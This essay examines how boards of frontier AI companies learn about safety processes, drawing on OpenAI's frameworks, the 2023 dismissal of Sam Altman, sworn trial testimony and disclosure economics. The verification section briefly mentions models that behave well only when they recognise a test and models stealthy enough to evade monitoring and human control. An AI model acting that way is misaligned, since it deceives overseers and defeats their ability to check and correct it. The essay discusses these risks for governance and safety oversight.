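# Can the boards of frontier AI companies oversee safety processes they cannot verify?

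## How safety information reaches a board of directors

A company's board of directors is the group legally responsible for overseeing it. The board appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and monitors the risks the company takes. Management, which consists of the chief executive and other officers, runs the company day to day. At companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems on its own. To contain these risks, the companies rely on safety processes, which are defined procedures, such as tests, reviews or approvals, that a model must pass before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it.

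Directors rarely see safety processes at work and instead hear about them from the managers whose performance they have to judge. This difficulty became public after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. A director later said that inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes had made it impossible to know how well those processes worked.

### What directors do, and whom they serve

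The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the standard international guidance on boards, the non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015, revised 2023). Under it, a board selects and replaces senior executives, reviews how the company manages risk, and satisfies itself that the main information and compliance systems are fundamentally sound. Directors do not run these systems themselves. Directors have a similar role in Delaware, whose courts set much of US company law. Harvard's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* explains that they must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system for central risks and attend to what it reports.

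Most directors of large companies are non-executive, meaning they hold no management post and give the company only part of their time. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) describes how this makes them depend on executives for information, and how executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The board (the principal) is legally responsible, while the executives (its agents) do the work and know far more about it. The OECD acknowledges that non-executive directors do not usually have the same access to information as managers. It proposes giving them direct contact with people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and outside advice at the company's expense. It adds that directors should know the possible shortcomings of any complex risk models their company relies on. A set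 of AI safety tests is arguably such a model.

Two legal forms affect whom a board serves. A nonprofit parent has no shareholders and controls a for-profit company, and its directors must serve its stated mission. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose, and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, against the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI combines the two forms, with a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controlling the business. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove some of its directors. These arrangements may change what directors care about, but directors with a safety mission still get test results from the same managers.

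### One release, from test results to board paper

Suppose a company has trained a new model and plans to release it in six weeks. The company and its numbers are imaginary, but its rules come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

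**Test results.** OpenAI puts each model through automated tests and decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Suppose the imaginary company has its model attempt 20 simulated break-ins, with a warning score of 12. The model succeeds in 11, but the simulated network crashed in two of the nine failures, so the true figure could be as high as 13. The documents at this stage are the test logs, which show the crashes but not any danger the company never tested for. Schuett lists other reasons for doubt: laboratory results may be a poor guide to behaviour in the real world, and the people who run the tests are often the people who built the model. They have strong incentives to release it quickly and may unintentionally play down a worrying result.

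**The written safety report.** The testers compile the scores into a Capabilities Report and must add any noteworthy observations that affect how to interpret the scores. Someone has to decide whether the crashes get a paragraph, a footnote, or no mention. Suppose they get a footnote. Running the tests again would show whether the crashes affected the score, but it would take a week. With a score of 11, the reviewers may conclude that no further action is necessary. If they had found that the model was over the threshold, the company would also have needed a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains.

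**Internal review.** The report goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The group can ask for a deeper investigation, including tests by human experts. It then makes a recommendation and gives its reasons, but the recommendation can hide how divided the members were. OpenAI also wants the group's requests for further action to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is sensible management but also mildly discourages the group from asking for more. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that addresses Californian and European rules, says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. Reviewers who noticed the footnote and took the same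 approach here would hold the model back or demand safeguards.

**The chief executive's decision.** The chief executive (or the designated person) makes the final decision on whether to release, accepts whatever risk remains, and can act without the advisory group. This step produces a written justification of why the risk is acceptable. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it should include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the imaginary company, the justification rests on the score being below 12, so those conditions should include a possible fault in the test. The launch date is now two weeks away.

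**The board paper.** Management then writes a summary for the directors. At OpenAI the readers would be the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors assigned to oversee safety, which OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* presents as an independent oversight body. The committee can review decisions and demand reports from management, and the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, says the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has resolved safety concerns. Yet the Preparedness Framework promises the committee only "visibility into processes". It doesn't name any document that must reach the directors or set a date by which they must have it. The imaginary board paper's only sentence on the subject says that the model did not reach the threshold for dangerous cyber capability. Everyone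 along the way wrote something defensible, but the paper doesn't mention the crashed networks, so no director has any reason to ask about them.

Giving a board safety information late can do as much damage as leaving it out. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major models appeared roughly every 110 days, so a board that meets quarterly would have about one meeting per release. If the information arrives after the launch, the full board can still reverse the decision, but users will already have had the model. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall it. OpenAI's 2025 text provides a fast track for sudden risks, which has the chair of the advisory group coordinate with management but does not mention the directors.

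### The other channels

Safety information reaches a board through four channels: management's reports, internal audit, external evaluators and employees. The last three are valuable mostly to the extent that they bypass the management reporting chain.

Internal audit is a unit inside the company, independent of senior management, that checks whether controls work and reports to the board. Schuett, who proposed that AI developers set up such units, writes that a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account. An auditor who pulled the logs of the imaginary release would have found the crashes. But auditors can miss problems or come under senior management's influence. When he wrote his article, Schuett found no public sign that the leading developers had an internal audit unit. Writing in December 2025, Gomez and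 colleagues found little evidence that independent checks at these companies extended beyond technical tests and security certificates to governance or compliance with the safety frameworks.

External evaluators are outside organisations that test a company's models or check its safety processes. METR, for example, tests for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research looks for deception. Whether they give the board a separate channel of information depends on who receives their findings. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI seeks outside tests when it judges that a release warrants them and they are available and feasible. Any independent opinion on the evidence goes into the material for the Safety Advisory Group. An evaluator's warning therefore reaches directors through the same board paper as everything else, unless they ask for the original. A board could follow the OECD's suggestion of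 independent advice and hire its own evaluator.

Employees often know the most about safety problems because they see them firsthand, as did the tester who watched the simulated network crash. OpenAI allows any employee to raise concerns about breaches of its framework and to request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. It promises to investigate concerns, but the framework does not commit it to telling the board. The OECD recommends that a board committee offer staff a confidential contact point. Even then, as Schuett notes, loyalty and fear of retaliation keep people quiet, so a board cannot treat the absence of complaints as evidence that safety processes are working.

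Companies also publish safety information, separately from what they tell their boards. They release system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI undertakes to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases, but reserves the right to redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property. These redactions are unnecessary for directors, who owe the company confidentiality, but directors need the information earlier, while they can still stop a release. A company could publish a long system card on launch day after telling its board almost nothing. It could also keep its board well informed while leaving the public to take its word. Outside readers can criticise what a company publishes but, unlike the board, cannot overrule the chief executive.

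### Three levels of verification

"Verifying" a safety process can mean three quite different things, and a good deal of confusion about boards comes from running them together.

The least demanding check is whether people followed the process, such as whether the advisory group received a Capabilities Report before the launch and whether someone with authority signed the decision. An internal auditor or a determined director can establish this from dated records and interviews. The imaginary release would pass. This check is useful because a company in a hurry may skip steps, but a company with what Schuett calls a box-ticking mindset could also pass it.

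It is harder to check whether the process detects the dangers it is meant to detect. The imaginary release fails this check because a test that breaks down in two runs out of 20 can miss a capable model. In a good example of such a check from OpenAI, testers train an AI agent to misbehave, or pose as a misbehaving agent themselves, and count how much of the harmful behaviour the monitoring system catches. This takes technical skill and access to the company's systems. Specialists on an internal audit team can do it, as can external evaluators if the company lets them in. Few directors could do it themselves, but they can ask whether anyone has and what share of the harmful behaviour the monitors missed.

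The most demanding check is whether the AI system is safe, meaning that it will not cause severe harm when millions of people use it and connect it to tools that do not yet exist. Probably nobody can establish this at present. Schuett argues that testers cannot cover all relevant capabilities, that many of the risks have no precedent from which to estimate them, and that a future model might behave well only because it recognises a test. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes training a model to behave as intended as only one layer of protection, alongside closed test environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also defines a risk tier for a model so stealthy that monitoring could not reliably rule out its evading human control, in which case the second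 kind of check would start to fail as well.

It is reasonable to expect directors to know which checks someone independent has made and how much risk the company's management is accepting on their behalf, but it would be unfair to fault them for not knowing that a model is safe.

### The evidence on whether such oversight works

The evidence is very uneven. Former OpenAI directors and executives have given detailed sworn testimony, but it covers only one company, and the witnesses have a stake in how the events are told. Economists can derive what a manager would reveal to a board under stated assumptions, but the results are only as good as those assumptions. Statistical studies cover many boards, but in other industries. Accident investigations and court rulings reconstruct what directors knew before particular disasters. They exist because something went wrong, so they cannot show how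 often oversight succeeds, and evidence from the AI incidents of 2026 has the same bias. Most arrangements for checking management's reports, such as giving evaluators continuing access inside a company, are too new to have a track record.

Company documents are the easiest evidence to get, but readers are also most likely to overrate them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the published frameworks. It gave one company 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions, based on a line that assigns final decisions to the board or its risk management committee, and 10% for involving external auditors. These grades measure what a company has committed to paper, not whether the committee ever meets.

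Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on the boards of frontier AI companies, such as giving some boards an internal auditor and others none, then comparing what each board learned. There are only a handful of these companies, and they have little reason to let a researcher randomly assign how they are governed.

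## What OpenAI's directors were told before November 2023

The most detailed evidence about what a frontier AI company's board knows comes from OpenAI in the year before its directors dismissed Sam Altman. Several people who worked with him have since described what he told colleagues about safety reviews and what the directors later found out. Altman disputes their portrayal of him as dishonest, and no court has decided who is right.

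These accounts vary in strength. Some come from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Witnesses testified in court or in a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial. Other claims are public but unsworn, such as those that Helen Toner, a former director, made in interviews. The rest are reported, meaning that a journalist got them from insiders, who are often anonymous. An oath gives witnesses a strong reason to be truthful, but a truthful witness may still be wrong when repeating what a colleague said.

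### From ChatGPT to a new board

In the autumn of 2023, six people sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The outside directors were Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out at the time that the company's charter allowed the directors to halt its efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs general tasks better than humans.

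The main events were these:

- November 2022: OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that the directors had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter (public but unsworn). The transcript is in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*.
- Winter 2022: Altman told the directors that three changes to a new model, GPT-4, had passed a safety review (reported).
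- October 2023: Toner co-published a paper that seemed to favour OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. By her account, Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. In the same month, two executives told directors that they could not trust him (public but unsworn).
- 17 November 2023: The board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. Its public reason, which ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* quotes, was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Emmett Shear soon replaced her.
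- 21 November 2023: The board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Of the four directors behind the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept his seat, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined.
- 8 March 2024: OpenAI announced the end of an outside law firm's review, and Altman returned to the board, as Fortune (2024) reported. Three new directors joined with him.

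The ChatGPT launch is the best known of Toner's complaints and probably one of the weaker ones. OpenAI had offered developers the underlying model since March 2022, and staff reportedly considered the chatbot a low-key research preview, so managers may not have thought the board needed to know. In January 2026, Toner described the episode in less personal terms, telling the Swiss broadcaster SRF that it showed how fast companies make decisions under competitive pressure. Still, directors who learn of a product from social media cannot ask before its release which safety reviews it passed.

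### Three changes to GPT-4

The complaints about safety processes all involve the deployment safety board, an internal review body that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft set up to approve releases and that is separate from the board of directors. The directors relied largely on Altman for information about the company, and Toner called him their main source.

Altman seems to have told OpenAI's directors something false in winter 2022. He said that the deployment safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders.

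This is a reported claim. Toner has made a broader one, though not under oath, that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes on multiple occasions. Her statement is consistent with Hagey's account, but the two may not be independent, since Toner could have been one of the insiders.

If the account is right, the directors were misinformed at the least demanding level of verification, which is whether people followed the process. A director could have caught the error without understanding GPT-4, since anyone who asked for the three dated approvals would have received only one. The problem in the imaginary release with the crashed test networks would be harder to catch, because every sentence in that board paper was defensible, and a director has little to check when a statement is true but leaves something out.

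Altman might have misunderstood what the reviewers had decided, or spoken too soon about approvals he expected. Toner acknowledged that Altman could offer an innocuous explanation for any single incident. His intent matters a great deal to whether he deserved dismissal, but less to the quality of the board's oversight, because directors who believed that all three enhancements had passed would have made the same mistakes whether or not he meant to mislead them.

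### GPT-4 in India

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the deployment safety board had reviewed it. Hagey describes a test rather than a deployment and adds that Altman failed to tell the directors about it. The claim about the directors comes from Hagey's reporting, not from sworn testimony.

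Neither account identifies who eventually told the directors. A news item on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, lists the episode as one of the warning signs that led to the dismissal, but it is a weak source for what the directors were thinking.

Here, too, people did not follow the process, but asking for the approval would not have helped, because directors can only ask for the paperwork of a release they have heard of. To find other releases, they would need someone to compare complete lists of deployments and approvals, or a rule that sends every breach to them within a few days. The rule would also have to cover Microsoft, because a partner that helps run the review but has its own products to launch can break the process without OpenAI's managers deciding anything.

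Campbell testified that the model released in India did not pose a huge risk and that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Her position is reasonable, though it also suggests an innocent reason for the silence, since a manager who believes a breach did no harm may not think it worth a director's time. But a board that hears only about harmful breaches will learn that a process is unreliable when it is too late to fix it easily.

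### The legal department and GPT-4 Turbo

Murati testified about a statement Altman made to her, not to the directors. In a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, she said he had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* describes the statement as incorrect. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports it as a lie and quotes the lawyer asking whether Altman was telling the truth "as you understand it". That wording limits the question to Murati's own understanding. She knew first-hand what Altman had said to her, but she did not necessarily know what the lawyers had concluded or whether Altman knew it.

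The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The directors heard about the matter from Sutskever, who sent them a memo in autumn 2023. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, another executive. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that the screenshots in this section had all come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, though at the time he thought he knew. He told the lawyers he had since learned the critical importance of firsthand knowledge.

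If Murati is right, the process failed earlier than in the other two episodes, when someone had to decide whether the review applied at all. This is still a question of whether people followed the process, but an auditor who checks only the files of reviewed models could easily miss it, because a model that was never reviewed has no file. The remedy is to require a signed exemption from the legal department and to show the board a list of exemptions.

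The episode also complicates the advice that directors should talk to executives other than the CEO. If Murati had believed what Altman told her, she could have repeated it to the board, and the directors would have heard the same wrong answer from two people.

### What a genuine approval would have shown

Even with a perfectly accurate account of the approvals, the directors would have known only that reviews had taken place. They would still have needed to know whether the reviews could detect danger, which is the second level of verification, and the reviewers themselves had little to base their judgments on. In her deposition, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry. According to Lopatto's (2026) live notes on the trial, Toner described the deployment safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Her testimony was sworn, but the notes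 are only a journalist's brief paraphrase, and Toner was a director watching the process from some distance.

The directors could have done more to inform themselves. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release by trying to make it misbehave, describes an encounter with OpenAI's board. He writes that the board had not tried GPT-4 before its early release and was unaware of its jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. He made this claim publicly but not under oath. Trying the model for an afternoon would have given the directors better questions to ask, though it would not have verified the model's safety. Toner says the directors had been trying to set up better structures and processes before the crisis.

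### How the directors came to distrust Altman

Toner's complaint went beyond safety reviews. She said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. For example, she said he had not told the directors that he owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. According to Hagey, Altman said he did not benefit from it. In the deposition shown at the trial, Toner attributed his dismissal to a pattern of behavior rather than a single cause, and her concerns included his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

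McCauley, also under oath, gave a similar account. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that followed the trial, reports that she joined the board in 2018 cautiously optimistic that it could resist investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed, and she testified that the directors came to doubt what Altman told them. Senior staff had also complained to them, and McCauley said the board was hearing that others were copying his dishonesty. If that was true, the board had reason to doubt what those people told it as well.

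Sutskever did the most to turn these doubts into a dismissal. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly to Altman. That happened because several directors left the board. After he raised his concerns with the three outside directors, they asked for supporting screenshots. He confirmed at the trial that he responded with a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent the memo as a disappearing email to the outside directors but not to Altman, who he thought would find a way to end the discussions.

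The directors got this information through the employee channel, but they got it late. Toner said that the two executives who spoke up in October 2023 had not previously felt comfortable sharing their experiences. The evidence was also poor. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. The directors had therefore come to depend heavily on her as they tried to escape their dependence on Altman. Sutskever also testified that he fully believed what Murati told him and that it had not occurred to him to question the other people he named. His memo suggested that the directors talk to some of them, but he did not know whether anyone had.

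Much of this material is still hard to judge. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* described memos by several staff members, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of them as an accumulation of "alleged deceptions and manipulations". These are allegations, and a long list of them is weaker evidence if many come from the same few people.

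In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued from their experience that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. The second claim is doubtful. OpenAI had an unusual mission and a nonprofit board, but a company that reported every safety approval and every breach to its directors would have been a better test of self-governance. Toner's proposals in January 2026 follow more closely from what happened. She told SRF that the board had not received the information it needed to do its job, and she called for companies to disclose how they make decisions and to let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim.

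### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Testifying under oath on 12 May 2026, Altman disputed witnesses' portrayal of him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When a lawyer for Elon Musk, who had brought the case, said that business associates had called Altman deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that (Bloomberg, 2026, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). These answers were general, and neither report includes an explanation from him of the three enhancements, the release in India or the legal department's supposed decision.

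Altman's stronger defence is the review by WilmerHale, a law firm that a special committee of the new board hired on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They concluded that the board fired him because trust had broken down, not because it was worried about how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

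The new directors have relied on that last finding since. Taylor cited it in reply to Toner's 2024 interview and added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. In *The Economist*, he and Summers wrote that the review rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" had made it necessary to replace Altman, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

Taylor and Summers are right that the directors did not dismiss Altman because they thought a product was dangerous. A few weeks after the dismissal, Toner also denied that the board wanted to slow OpenAI's work and said the issue was trust, not AI safety (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). However, a director can have no complaint about a model and still object to wrong information about which reviews it passed. The published finding lists statements to investors, customers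 and business partners, but not statements to the board, which were the ones Toner complained about. Taylor and Summers therefore claimed more than the summary supports when they ruled out any kind of safety concern.

The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is harder for his critics to dismiss. If the lawyers had found a clear series of lies to the board, they might have been expected to use stronger language. But few kinds of conduct oblige a board to dismiss a chief executive, and the summary does not include the lawyers' assessment of any particular incident. The lawyers also confirmed that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons. This means the directors did believe Altman had been less than candid, but it does not establish whether they were correct.

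Outsiders cannot resolve this by reading the review. OpenAI's summary is a few paragraphs long, describes several briefings to the special committee, and mentions no written report. Toner and McCauley assumed there was one when they complained that the company had not made it available to employees, the press or the public. It remains unclear whether a full written report exists.

The review's independence can also be questioned. Taylor and Summers joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and their committee then supervised the inquiry into him. But Sutskever, who had no obvious reason to protect Altman, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence. The investigators had interviewed him, but he said he was too removed from their work to judge it.

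### What the trial left undecided

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a money-making business. Although the case was mainly about the mission and the money, his lawyers spent much time on Altman's 2023 dismissal because it bore on Altman's credibility and on whether the nonprofit board really controlled the company.

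They also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to explain how nonprofit boards should work. He told the jury that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the nonprofit's mission. The lawyers then asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. He said it would also be unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information.

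Schizer's answer supports the view that directors should at least know whether a model went through the required review. But his testimony is not evidence of what happened at OpenAI, because he was giving an opinion on facts that Musk's side still had to prove. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, and he had never testified as an expert before. A lawyer for Microsoft, also a defendant, objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it to say what a nonprofit board is responsible for. That seems right for the question he answered, but a board that wanted to know whether the review could detect danger would need someone who understood the technology.

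The jury did not have to weigh any of this because it found that Musk had sued too late. Its nine members reached that finding unanimously on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports her remark that a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding on timing. Musk said he would appeal.

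Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the nonprofit's mission. It also made no finding on whether Altman misled the directors, so the verdict supports neither his account nor his accusers'. The trial was useful mainly because several of the participants testified under oath.

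### Why the board reversed the dismissal

WilmerHale found that the directors thought dismissing Altman would ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied it with computing power, and announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new AI division. Employees could therefore have continued their work at Microsoft, leaving the directors in control of a company with few staff.

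Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, so the board lost the support of the two people who had supplied most of its evidence. Sutskever testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. According to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, Murati said she backed Altman's return because OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Both could have acted for these reasons without changing their minds about his honesty.

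Toner has offered further reasons why employees signed the letter, though not under oath. She said employees heard that they had to choose between Altman's immediate return and the company's destruction, although other outcomes were possible. She also said that some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares, and that others feared Altman would retaliate against his critics. It is difficult to test how much fear contributed, because frightened and loyal employees would have signed the same letter. Toner also told the *Wall Street Journal* that an OpenAI lawyer had pressed her to resign at once, warning that she would otherwise breach her legal duties if the company collapsed. She thought that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that he definitely disagreed at the time.

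The directors made their position worse by being reluctant to explain the dismissal. In Hagey's account, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain it or resign, or the executive team would quit. The directors had planned the dismissal in secret because, Toner said, Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine them if he had known. She may have been right, but the secrecy meant that they did not hear his answers to the accusations before acting on them. WilmerHale criticised them for moving quickly, without a full inquiry and without warning key stakeholders. Sutskever also called the process rushed, and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

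The reversal had more to do with the directors' lack of practical power over the employees and partner who could take the company's work elsewhere than with a lack of information. The directors also lacked a public explanation that might have kept some of those people on their side. They had lacked reliable information about safety processes when they needed it to oversee releases, but by November 2023 they had enough information to convince themselves that they could not work with Altman. WilmerHale found that they were legally entitled to dismiss him.

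The missing explanation was probably the more avoidable problem. Publishing Sutskever's memo would have exposed Murati and spread unchecked accusations. But if Hagey's account of the three enhancements is correct, the directors had an example they could have stated in a sentence and supported with a record of approvals. It is impossible to know whether that would have changed many minds, particularly among employees with shares to sell, but it would at least have given them something to weigh against the prospect of losing the company. Checking a safety process first-hand therefore also lets a board show other people why it acted on what it found.

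### The limits of a single case

Nearly everyone who has described these events has a stake in them. Toner and McCauley are defending a decision that lost them their board seats. Altman is defending his reputation, and Taylor and Summers are defending the decision to keep him. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Murati and Sutskever have each founded one. But Sutskever also testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Because criticizing Altman could have hurt Sutskever financially, his criticism is somewhat more credible, but what Murati told him is still secondhand.

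The public evidence is also weaker on what the directors heard than on the deployment safety board. Murati's and Campbell's statements about the safety board are sworn, but the claim that Altman told the directors about three approvals when only one existed rests on reporting. Participants' memories of conversations several years ago are unlikely to settle much of the dispute, but the safety board's records for the enhancements, the Indian release and GPT-4 Turbo could.

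OpenAI's board and safety oversight have changed since then. Fortune (2024) reported in September that the company had added directors, created an anonymous hotline for staff and set up a safety committee on which Altman does not sit. OpenAI was also unusual in 2023 because a small nonprofit board controlled a fast-growing business, and its difficulties may have had as much to do with personalities as with how information reached the directors. The case became public because the board's relationship with Altman collapsed. If another board had caught a false safety report early and corrected it in private, there would be no testimony to compare with OpenAI's.

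## What economic theory predicts when a board relies on management's reports

OpenAI's directors got most of their information from the person they had to judge. Economists have studied that problem for decades, usually between a seller and a buyer, or a company and its investors. One side knows something, the other has to act on it, and the two want somewhat different things. At a frontier AI company, management knows how a safety test went, the board can stop a release, and management, without necessarily being reckless, is keener to release than the board would be with the same facts.

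Economists look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither side could do better by changing only its own conduct. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory of strategic communication into two approaches. In one, people can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they say. In the other, nobody can verify anything, and lying carries no penalty. Management's reports to a board contain both verifiable and unverifiable statements.

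### Why silence can give bad news away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asks what a seller would reveal if he could keep quiet but not lie. His example is a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". "At least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The buyer assumes the worst that the statement allows, so the seller does best by telling the whole truth. Economists call this unravelling, because each seller who speaks up makes those who stay silent look worse.

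Suppose a test gives every AI model a safety score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. A board that reasoned like Grossman's buyer would treat a missing score as a zero and refuse to release the model. Even a manager whose model scored 5 would then gain slightly by reporting it, so the board would learn every score without investigating, as long as management knew the board could check.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product, and he called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He noted that the buyer must be able to verify each piece of data and also the salesman's statement that he has reported everything he knows. Milgrom found another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. He set it aside because a buyer would not sensibly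 ignore precise information. This equilibrium is easier to imagine in a boardroom, because managers have little reason to write a good board paper if directors approve every release regardless of its contents.

Milgrom then supposed that the buyer could absorb only some of the data. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman shows the most favourable data. Suppose a company runs 20 tests whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the board paper has room for five. The best five would typically range from about 95 down to 76 and average 86, although all 20 average 50. Sceptical directors would not overestimate the overall average, because they would assume that none of the other 15 scores beat the lowest one they saw. But they still wouldn't know which tests went badly, and for safety a single bad result can matter more than the average. For example, a model that scores 95 for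 refusing to help with biological weapons and 3 for staying inside its test environment has a serious failing that its average of 49 would not reveal. Directors can avoid this problem by choosing for themselves which five results to read.

### When the board does not know whether anyone ran the test

In Grossman's example, the buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. A board often doesn't know whether management has run a test, so a missing result might mean that the result was bad or that nobody ran the test. Milgrom suggested studying what happens when the amount of data is unknown, but did not pursue it. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the company's future earnings. One of them starts from uncertainty about whether managers have the information at all.

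Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, explain why a manager discloses some results and withholds others. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no information or is withholding it, so a manager can conceal bad news by staying silent. The manager discloses any result above a certain cut-off and withholds the rest. At the cut-off, the manager does equally well by disclosing or withholding, because the result is exactly what investors would infer from silence.

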